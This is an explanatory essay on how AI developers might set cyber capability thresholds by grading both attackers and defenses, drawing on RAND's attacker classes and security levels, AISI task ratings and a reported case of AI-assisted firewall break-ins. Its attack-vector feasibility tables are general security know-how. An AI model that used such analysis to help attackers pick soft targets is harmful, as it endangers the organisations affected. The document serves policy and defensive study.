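# Grading attackers and defenses together: could a two-axis scale define dangerous AI cyber capability?

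## Why an AI cyber threshold might need two axes

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer commits to adding safeguards, tightening security, or holding the model back. The companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in documents that most of them call safety frameworks or policies. Of the twelve policies that the nonprofit evaluator METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contained capability thresholds, and help with cyberattacks was among the dangers they covered most often.

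*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments under which, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. In the paper's example, a model's coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in forms that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of them has the model and can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

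The form appeals to people who disagree about AI, since someone who expects no dangerous capability for decades gives up little by promising to react to one. But much depends on how the "if" is worded. If the condition is set too low, the developer restricts a model that threatens nobody. In cybersecurity, that also takes a tool away from defenders, who look for the same flaws as attackers to fix them. If the condition is set too high, or worded so loosely that nobody can tell when a model meets it, the safeguards come late. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these conditions too. METR quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

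Developers could instead base the condition on the computing power used in training, an estimate of the risk itself, or a particular disastrous outcome, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability is a better guide, and it is easier to estimate than risk, which is what everyone cares about. This is largely why capability has become the usual choice.

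### Uplift, and what it depends on

Many thresholds concern uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with an AI system compared with the same attacker without it. A model that repeats what any search engine returns gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. Karnofsky describes an experiment that would settle whether a model gives uplift for weapons. Researchers would give the model, along with ordinary resources such as textbooks, to reasonably talented people with some time and money but no deep expertise. A control group would get everything except the model. The model gives uplift if the first group succeeds reasonably often, and more often than the second. Nobody can run that experiment with real weapons, but cybersecurity researchers can build a dummy network and let both groups attack it.

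Whether a model appears dangerous can depend on what it is compared with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes many frameworks for comparing a new model with earlier AI models instead of with people working without AI. Each release then looks like a small step beyond the last one, and a long series of acceptable steps can add up to an increase that nobody would have accepted at the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also faults Amazon for setting a threshold of "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material.

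An uplift figure also depends on what the two groups attack. The model appears to add little when the target is a server with a factory-set password, because most of the control group gets in too. It appears to add nothing when the target is a network that nobody in either group can enter. Its help is visible only on targets between those extremes, so testers can find large uplift or none in the same model, depending on the target they pick.

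### What an attack consists of

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty software, so a guessable password counts. An exploit is the method for using the weakness. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a fix, or patch, and a machine is unpatched until its owner installs it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Once the flaw becomes public, it becomes an "n-day", as TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* explains. This affects who can attack, because anyone can read about an n-day, but an attacker must find or buy a zero-day.

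A cyberattack usually takes more than a single exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack chain in which attackers scout for a target, exploit a vulnerability, keep their access, and then steal data or destroy systems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the chance of completing a chain as the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages worked.

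In an invented example, an attacker must get through five stages, each with a 90% chance of success. Multiplying those chances gives the attacker about a 59% chance of finishing. A defense that cuts the chance of success at one stage to 5% lowers the overall chance to about 3%. An AI model that guaranteed success at the other four stages would raise it only to 5%, while one that improved the odds at the defended stage from 5% to 50% would raise it to about 33%. This difference illustrates why the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back most. Different defenses put the bottleneck in different places, so help that matters little against one target can be decisive against another.

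Researchers measure whole attack chains on a cyber range, a simulated network that people or AI models can attack safely. One range at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each range has its own level of difficulty. When AISI described its ranges in 2026, they lacked the active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts that a well-run company would have.

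### The novice, the small business and the bank

A threshold that describes only the attacker, such as "the model helps a novice break into computers", treats easy and hard break-ins as the same capability. A model meets this threshold if it helps a novice get into the server of a small business whose owner has not installed updates for two years. A patient novice with a search engine might have managed that before AI, and the damage is one firm's records and perhaps a ransom. A model also meets the threshold if it helps a novice get into a bank with patched software, a second login step for every employee and staff who watch the network at night. That used to take a skilled team, so a model that lets novices do it gives a rare ability to a very large number of people.

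One attacker showed something close to both halves of this contrast. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group of low-to-medium skill used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The owners had left administration pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, and the investigators saw no use of flaws in the firewalls' software. The attacker then copied complete databases of login credentials at multiple organizations.

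The same attacker, using the same AI services, mostly failed against better-defended networks. The attacker's notes, stored unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, record patched software and closed entry points, and describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". The attacker then moved on to easier targets. AWS concludes that AI provided efficiency and scale, but not deeper skill. A highly skilled attacker might also skip well-defended networks when so many easier targets are available, but the repeated failures in the notes favor AWS's reading. Stronger models have appeared since February, so the case is a poor guide to where the limit lies now, but it does show that the same attacker with the same AI could succeed or fail depending on the kind of target.

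A threshold that specifies only the target has a different flaw, because it leaves out the attacker's skill. Suppose a developer commits to act once its model can automate attacks on hardened targets, meaning systems with security beyond ordinary practice. Jackson and colleagues ask whether the model must do this in the hands of a novice or an expert. An intelligence service that already breaks into banks may do it a few weeks sooner with the model. The same model might make such a break-in possible for an untrained teenager for the first time, and there are many more teenagers than intelligence services. The ambiguity also affects testing, and Jackson and colleagues warn that developers who leave expert attackers out of their evaluations may underestimate the risk.

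According to the Frontier Model Forum's review of its members' frameworks, most of the thresholds concern people with little skill, and the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled and well-funded groups, which could do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open how to compare uplift spread across a population of novices with uplift that lets one actor carry out one very large attack. It lists the attacker's expertise and how well protected the target is as separate considerations.

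The attacker's side would still matter if attacks were automated, because attackers differ in more than skill. Skill would matter less if a model could carry out an entire attack from a one-line instruction, since a novice and an expert would type the same line, and the Forum reports wide agreement that fully autonomous attack deserves a threshold of its own. But a state service can also pay for far more computing time, wait a year for the right moment, and begin with a bribed employee already inside the building, advantages the model doesn't supply.

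A usable threshold probably has to specify both an attacker and a target, each on a scale that different people would read the same way. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft, the research organization RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defenses into five levels, with each level likely to stop the class of the same number. A similar scale might supply the missing axis for judging how much an AI model helps attackers, although RAND built its scale for a different purpose. A second axis would also multiply the combinations that somebody has to test. It may be vague too, because the Forum finds little agreement on what counts as "best practice" security, and five ill-defined grades of defense would be little better than the word "hardened".

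### Hardness, criticality and number

Target hardness is how difficult a system is to compromise, given its defenses. It is easily confused with criticality, which is how much harm the system's loss would do, and with how many such systems exist. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, as Jackson and colleagues reproduce it, combines all three in the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems".

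Yet how critical a target is doesn't determine how well it is defended. A town's water plant might run its pumps from a computer with a factory-set password, which makes it critical and soft. A game studio might guard an unreleased title with excellent security, though its theft would do the public little harm. Small-business servers are mostly soft and individually unimportant, but there are a great many of them.

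Anterola and colleagues use a formula for expected harm that helps to keep these apart. For each type of attack over a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A target's hardness affects a given attacker's chance of success, and its criticality is the harm each success causes. The number of targets influences the number of attempts but doesn't determine it, since attackers may try one bank a thousand times and never attack most small firms. With invented figures again, 50,000 attempts on small businesses, at a 10% success rate and $20,000 of damage per success, cause $100 million of expected damage. Ten attempts on major banks, at a 1% success rate and $1 billion per success, also cause $100 million. Someone who looked only at hardness would consider the bank attacks the more serious problem, even though the expected damage is the same.

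The FortiGate case is evidence both for and against a two-axis scale. AI helped the attacker breach more weakly defended networks but helped little against well-defended ones. A table of attackers against defenses would show only that a low-skilled attacker can enter a badly protected network, which was true before AI. Any threshold built on such a table also needs a separate measure of how many networks the attacker can breach.

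Hardness can also change overnight. If someone finds a zero-day in software that thousands of companies run, all of them become easier to break into for whoever has the exploit, even though none of them has changed anything. A hardness grade therefore has to include an assumption about which flaws the attacker already knows.

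## How RAND grades attackers

AI developers often describe their security goals by the attackers they hope to keep out, but a phrase such as "sophisticated criminals" can mean different things to different security teams. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives them a common vocabulary by defining five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class combines people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and prior access, and its budget covers one specific operation.

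| Class and title | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the victim |
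| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million (insiders have far less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the victim; for insiders, significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
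| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state resources |

Each definition sets the upper limit of its class. An operation falls in OC2 if it exceeds OC1 and is at most roughly comparable to what one capable person could do with several weeks and $10,000. The classes are also cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do anything an OC3 operation can. RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum, so the $10,000 figure doesn't mark a sudden change in capability.

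The steps between classes are uneven. OC1 and OC2 each consist of one person, and differ in skill, time and money. OC3, a crime syndicate, and OC4, the routine work of a major intelligence service, have the same maximum budget per person, $100,000. But the intelligence service has people who can recruit informants or get into buildings, and the backing of a state that can tap communications and give them legal cover.

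The budgets probably understate the resources of the top classes. People often price an attack by the cost of buying or developing its tools, such as $500,000 for a way to run code through the Chrome browser. RAND points out that a state that already owns such a tool can use it many times, so one more attack costs it far less. An intelligence service could stay within a $10 million budget while using equipment and exploits that cost far more to build.

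### One attacker, several classes

RAND grades operations, not the groups that carry them out. A skilled hacker group that spends months on one company is running an OC3 operation, while the same group's lower-priority work falls in OC2. An experienced hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of strangers is running an OC1 operation. The most capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for only a handful of targets. So a company deciding whether it must withstand a certain country's spies has to estimate how badly that country wants what the company has.

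The titles are only examples, and RAND specifies that a category's definition overrides its title. A small country's security service with ten hackers and $1 million therefore belongs in OC3, although it is neither a crime syndicate nor an insider.

The FortiGate attacker went after whatever was open and moved on from networks that were harder to break into. That behavior points to OC1 or OC2 on RAND's definitions, even if AWS underestimated the attacker's skill and the person was an expert.

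### The feasibility table

To estimate what each class can do, RAND drew up a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a way of getting closer to the target, here a model's weights. Some categories cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code or compromising passwords. Others cover tampering with suppliers, breaking into buildings and pressuring employees. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it against a real victim, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that had never become public.

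RAND then gave every vector a score from 1 to 5 for each class. The score stands for the chance that one operation of that class succeeds with that vector against one arbitrary target. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These nine rows show how differently the scores can behave:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
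| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discovering a single zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many zero-days on hand ("at scale") | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
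| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class if it scores above 1. By that rule, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is between OC2 and OC3, where the scores for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4. Above OC3 the list of feasible vectors grows more slowly, but the number with a better than 80% chance of success rises from two for OC3 to nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5.

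Some scores barely rise as attackers get stronger. Configuration mistakes score 2 for an amateur and only 3 for the best-funded operation, presumably because even a well-funded attacker can't exploit a mistake the victim hasn't made. RAND's scores combine the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to use it, and the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. Willingness is probably why military takeover scores so low even for countries with large armies. The scores therefore depend partly on the victim and on what the attacker stands to gain, and aren't pure measures of attacker strength.

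A score of 1 also doesn't mean that an attack is impossible. If a vector works 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance of at least one success. RAND notes that the combined chance rises when many operations of a class are likely. This matters most at the bottom of the scale, because there are many amateurs and some will succeed by luck with vectors that the table lists as out of their reach.

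### Where the scores came from

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government national security staff specializing in information security, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. The rest were two specialists in insider threats and four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organizations.

The experts first estimated how feasible the vectors were for each class. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, because RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This catches bad errors efficiently, but a score nobody challenged may have had either broad support or little attention. The tentative scores could also have shifted later opinions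 toward them.

Some experts replied with ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't take a true average. It describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. It also set aside opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a judgment that a vector was infeasible for a class whose attackers had already used it several times.

The experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks, and more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their views varied widely on physical intrusion, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual kinds of access to data. They differed especially on side-channel attacks, in which a spy recovers secrets from by-products of computing such as stray electromagnetic signals, and on zero-days at scale, meaning a ready supply of unknown flaws instead of one found for a particular attack. Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible attacks specific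 to AI systems were.

The scores for states are therefore the least certain, and RAND suspects that its estimates are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who relies on published cases will miss most of what OC5 can do.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reused the classes, with the same definitions, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. They listed 44 vectors and consulted 20 experts, who rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including OC1. In the 2024 table, all five human intelligence vectors had scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2.

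Several things could explain the difference. Someone can let a valuable idea slip while chatting at a party, which can't happen with terabytes of weights. The 2026 list also includes new vectors, such as drawing secrets out of people in conversation. The scoring method changed too. Researchers combined experts' yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale, so a high score may reflect wide agreement that an attack is possible rather than a high chance that it works. Whatever the reasons, an amateur's prospects depended heavily on the target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the vectors open to every class of attacker, such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, succeed mainly because of defenders' failures.

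### An average tech company as the victim

RAND told its experts to assume that the victim is an average tech company with only widely available security. This corresponds roughly to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five grades of defense. RAND considers SL1 unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers. But if an attack vector consists of overcoming a specific defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts were to assume that the victim has that defense.

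So the table has five grades of attacker but, for most vectors, only one grade of target. OC3's score of 4 for finding and exploiting a zero-day is an estimate for an ordinary company. The score would presumably be lower against a bank with several independent layers of security, but the table doesn't show how much lower. It therefore provides roughly one column of a matrix of attackers against defenses, and the other columns have to come from elsewhere.

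The scores are also awkward to combine. RAND counts a vector as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if the attacker still needs other vectors to get them. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of each stage in an attack chain, but RAND's scores can't be multiplied this way because they already allow for whether the attacker can complete the earlier steps. For example, OC1 gets a 2, or 20% to 40%, for expanding illegitimate access, which means turning a small foothold in a network into wider control. That score already includes the difficulty of getting the foothold, so multiplying it by the chance of a successful break-in would count that difficulty twice.

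RAND also scored each vector for whichever member of the class is best at it. OC3 gets a 4 for zero-days and a 5 for expanding illegitimate access. The zero-day score presumably describes a professional gang, while the access score might describe an employee who already has an account. The OC3 column may therefore describe an attacker with a gang's exploits and an employee's access, a combination that few real OC3 attackers have.

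### Can one line hold every attacker?

Skill, money and access don't always go together. A research manager at an AI company might have permission to open the folder that holds the weights without ever having written an exploit, while a talented outside hacker might spend months failing to reach it. At any other company the hacker would do better than the manager, so it makes little sense to call either of them the stronger attacker in general.

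Ranking one attacker above another is uncontroversial when the first has at least as much of everything. RAND's outside attackers can be ranked this way, since 1,000 specialists with $1 billion are ahead of ten professionals with $1 million in every respect. The method doesn't work for insiders, who have less money and expertise than the single professional in OC2 may have, but far more access than the syndicate in OC3.

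RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, and that it combines these in a single scale to allow rough comparisons. It advises readers to choose the class that best fits the attacker they fear and to adjust their defenses where that attacker differs from the description. It puts syndicates and insiders together in OC3 because it judges that robust defense against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Its recommended defenses against OC3 include the measures needed for both.

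That is a good answer for a company deciding how much security to buy, because paying for both sets of measures protects it from the whole class. But it means that an insider's place on the scale reflects the cost of the defense rather than the strength of the attacker. Someone who wants to know what a given attacker can do can't tell from "OC3" whether that attacker is an insider. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights would hinder a lone insider but might do little against a syndicate with a zero-day in the approval software.

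Putting insiders in OC3 can also mislead defenders. A company that reasonably expects no syndicate to spend $1 million attacking it might prepare only for OC2 and overlook the threat from its own employees. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company defended at that level.

Splitting OC3 into outsiders and insiders would remove the worst of the problem and add only one class. Grading skill, money and access separately would take much more work. Five grades of each would give 125 kinds of attacker, and pairing those with five grades of defense would give 625 combinations to assess instead of 25, which is more than anyone is going to test an AI model against.

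### Grading tasks by the expertise they need

The UK's AISI grades tasks instead of attackers. US AISI (2024), its American counterpart at the time, set out the scale in a joint report on tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reviewer judges how capable somebody would have to be to solve a hacking challenge:

- Level 0 means no cybersecurity skill.
- Level 1 is a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security.
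- Level 2 is an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.
- Level 3 is a practitioner with three to ten years.
- Level 4 is an expert, a veteran with deep knowledge of different areas.
- Levels 5 and 6 are moderately resourced and well-resourced nation states.

AISI rates each task separately in every domain it tests, out of nine that include finding vulnerabilities, operating in networks and planning attacks. One sample task required apprentice-level skill at finding the flaw but only non-expert skill in three other domains. Because a model can be strong in one domain and weak in another, the separate ratings avoid some of the compression in RAND's scale. However, they separate only kinds of skill, and they leave out money and prior access until the top two levels, which cover nation states. Those two levels measure a government's resources, while the four below measure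 a person's experience. The tasks in the 2024 tests went no higher than level 4.

These ratings depend on judgment too. The people who made or adapted a task proposed its difficulty, and an in-house researcher then adjusted the ratings for consistency. For 15 of the 47 tasks, which came from a public competition, the reviewers could also see how human competitors had done. In principle, though, testers can easily check such a rating by giving the task to people with two, five or 15 years of experience and seeing who solves it. They can't check RAND's scores for OC5 this way, because they would have to commission a $1 billion attack.

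UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used the labels slightly differently. It included only the four levels from technical non-expert to expert. It associated expert tasks with ten or more years of experience and apprentice tasks with less than one year, whereas the 2024 scale gave one to three years for apprentice tasks. Comparisons between the two documents need to account for this.

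The drift is small compared with the change in the models. In 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks with ten attempts at each. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time in April 2026.

Such a result doesn't mean that an expert-level model amounts to an OC3 attacker in RAND's terms. A human expert working alone for a few weeks with $10,000 runs an OC2 operation, and ten such experts with $1 million and several months run an OC3 one, but both teams could solve the same expert-level task. UK AISI cautions that these tasks test specific skills in isolation, not whole attack chains. The 2024 report likewise doesn't guarantee that a task resembles the real work of the people its level refers to. Hacking challenges also don't measure much of what sets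 OC4 apart, such as recruiting informants and entering buildings.

AISI also grades tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, so its scale has no top level. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. RAND's classes are partly defined by time, so a model that reliably finished three-week tasks would match OC2 on time, even if its user had no infrastructure and a budget of $50.

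## How RAND grades defenses by the attackers they stop

A company that knows which class of attacker it fears still has to decide how much security would be enough. RAND defines five security levels for this purpose, SL1 to SL5, and ties each one to the attacker class of the same number. For each level RAND also lists the controls it would expect as a minimum. The lists are long, but a few items give an idea of what each level involves:

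| Level | What a system at this level should stop | Some of the controls RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | A second login step for sensitive accounts; software updates within about two weeks; a commercial firewall and antivirus program |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys for access to the weights; a break-in test by an outside firm |
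| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access; a program to detect disloyal employees; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network for the weights; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

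Each level also includes every control from the levels below it.

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest level. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for their level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those specified for SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve because several of the necessary controls still needed to be developed. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against top-priority state operations.

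### What a step up costs

The first steps are fairly cheap. A company gets part of SL1 by using modern platforms and cloud providers. RAND advises against building its own security tools at this stage, because homemade tools are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones. SL2 is mostly well-known good practice, applied everywhere. For example, staff have seven days to install security updates on their devices, and someone qualified must be on call day and night.

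Researchers' work starts to change at SL3, because they can no longer make their own copies of the weights and must access them through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so a company may have to redesign its data centers. At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running, so if a critical system on the isolated network fails, engineers can't plug in a laptop to diagnose it.

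The SL4 limit on outgoing data would make a large model much slower to steal. RAND says the largest models take up terabytes of storage. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy one terabyte in about 17 minutes. The same theft would take almost 12 days at one megabyte per second, and about three years at ten kilobytes per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an excellent defense that wouldn't interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work.

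### How a control gets its level

RAND assigned controls to levels using the feasibility scores it had given each attack vector. It added a control against a vector at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector, which means a single operation has a better than 20% chance of succeeding.

Side-channel attacks, such as reading a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, are an example. RAND scores them 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so under the rule protection should begin at SL4. RAND's SL4 list does require protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that read stray signals, while its SL3 list doesn't. SL5 adds stronger measures, such as random noise and time delays. The rule doesn't account for these additions because it determines only the level at which protection begins.

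Seven other vectors become feasible at OC4, including getting an agent hired and using an investment to gain leverage over the company. The investment vector probably explains why SL4 includes vetting investors, which looks odd in a list of computer security measures.

The 20% cutoff is crude because it treats a vector that works 19% of the time the same as one that never works. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC3, so the rule requires no specific protection against them at SL3. If each gave a syndicate an independent 10% chance of success, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one would work. The true figure must be much lower, since one of the nine is a military takeover, which no criminal gang could carry out, and other SL3 controls may block some of the others.

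RAND used expert judgment for what the rule couldn't determine. The independent layers are there in case some other control fails, not to guard against a particular vector. RAND thinks such a failure is more likely when the attacker is a state with a large supply of zero-days. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four, and 0.4% with eight. This works only if the layers really are independent, and one administrator with the power to switch off all eight would undo most of the benefit.

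RAND also considered how controls interact, and revised its lists over several rounds of consultation, looking for compromises where experts disagreed. It says it followed no strict formula, so a second team could start from the same scores and arrive at somewhat different lists, particularly at the highest levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 controls would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

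The lists will also go out of date, because the scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND gave amateurs a 1 for finding and using a zero-day. If an AI model raised that to 2, the rule would require protection against zero-days at SL1, and companies that had changed nothing would fall below a level they used to meet. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and password cracking. It probably should have included finding zero-days, given how quickly models have since improved at expert-level security tasks.

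### Stopping an attacker and completing a list

RAND gives each security level a goal, which is to stop a certain class of attacker, and a benchmark, which is a list of controls. A company can complete the list and still miss the goal. It might have every SL3 control on its main servers but lose the weights because somebody left a second copy on a poorly protected machine. Another company might lack a few of the controls and be just as secure because it found another way to do what they do.

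RAND suggests using the benchmarks mainly to identify inadequate security, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that consistently falls short of the SL3 benchmarks may well be vulnerable to OC3 attackers, but meeting all of them doesn't show that it can stop those attackers.

Partial compliance is also difficult to judge. RAND's experts agreed more about which controls belonged on each list than about which ones contributed most to security. An auditor who finds 45 of 50 controls at a company would have trouble saying whether the missing five are minor or the most important ones.

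The goal is vague because "likely" has no stated probability. It could mean that 55% of operations fail or that 95% do. It's also unclear how many operations a system has to survive. Suppose an SL4 system stops nine out of ten OC4 operations, which seems to satisfy "likely thwart most". If ten such operations target it in a year, each with the same independent chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A company with something that several states want could therefore meet the definition of SL4 and still expect a theft.

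RAND's own figures allow a rough check of one claim, that SL1 security can "likely thwart" amateurs (OC1). The feasibility scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 security, so the OC1 scores describe amateurs attacking that level. Three vectors get a 3, meaning a 40% to 60% chance of success: deceiving staff, using exposed passwords or keys, and exploiting flaws that have a patch. The claim can still hold if most amateurs get stuck after the first success. Their lower score for turning a foothold into wider control makes the claim believable but leaves little margin.

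SL2 to SL5 can't be checked this way because RAND didn't score attackers against those levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went a little further in their 2026 study of AI know-how. They asked experts how feasible each attack was and whether defenders could mitigate it, then compared the answers to see which levels looked too weak or too strong. This is better than no check, but it compares one set of opinions with another.

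### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would come from attacking the system. RAND's benchmarks require such tests from SL2 upward. At SL3 the company pays an elite outside team, gives it the design and the code, and lets it act as an insider. At SL4 the testers also try to steal the weights, and some need experience dealing with intelligence agencies. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't imitate the most advanced state techniques, and proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises for systems of national importance, led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. These exercises would use zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' login details.

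A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If two people with $5,000 steal the weights in two weeks, the system is very unlikely to be at SL2, whatever controls it has. If they fail, the system might be secure or they might have had bad luck. Even if each attack had a 50% chance of success, four quarterly exercises would all fail about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time would take 59 independent failures in a row. At the maximum budget for each class, 59 attacks would cost $59 million for OC3 and $59 billion for OC5.

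Testers can save money by starting partway through an attack. If they start with a working employee account, they don't have to spend months obtaining one and can focus on whether the next layer of defense holds. Someone still has to estimate how often a real attacker would get that far. This approach also doesn't test methods that nobody wants to use in an exercise, such as threatening an engineer's family.

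A lack of known thefts is weak evidence that a system can stop state attackers. RAND notes that most of their intrusions go undiscovered for years. At the higher levels, deciding whether a system meets the goal will therefore probably always depend partly on expert judgment, though experts can use tests to rule out claims that are clearly false.

### Is hardness a single quantity?

RAND provides the best argument against its own scale. It warns that a company can't make up for weak security against one category of attack by spending more on defending against another. An attacker needs only one way in, so a company that has spent heavily on keeping hackers out of its network may still be defenseless against a bribed engineer.

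Suppose one company has an excellent network but hires carelessly, while another vets its staff carefully but runs old, unpatched servers. The first is the harder target for a hacker on another continent, but the second may be harder for an intelligence service that is good at placing agents. It makes little sense to ask which is harder in general, just as it made little sense to rank the research manager against the outside hacker.

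Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define each security level as a bundle of controls sufficient to deal with a class of attacker, rather than as a measurement of one quality. Because each bundle contains the one below it, a company with everything on the SL4 list is at least as well protected in every category as one with only the SL3 list. In effect, a system's level is that of its weakest category. Each company in the example lacks basic controls in one area, so neither would have a high level.

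This reply works for a company deciding how to protect its weights, because a thief will look for the weakest category. It also gives the company a reason to fix that category first. RAND recommends that a company have mature versions of one level's controls before investing in the next level.

It works less well for describing companies as they are. RAND also advises a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years to begin the slowest parts of the higher levels early. Such a company might have half the SL4 controls while still completing SL2. Calling it an SL2 company is correct under the weakest-category rule but hides most of what it has done.

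It could also hide what an AI model has done. A novice with a new model might break into a company over the internet, through network defenses that meet SL4. If the company's personnel screening meets only SL2, the novice has defeated an SL2 target under the weakest-category rule. Anyone using that label to judge the model would badly underestimate it, since the weak screening played no part in the attack. The relevant grade for judging the model is that of the defenses the attacker had to get through.

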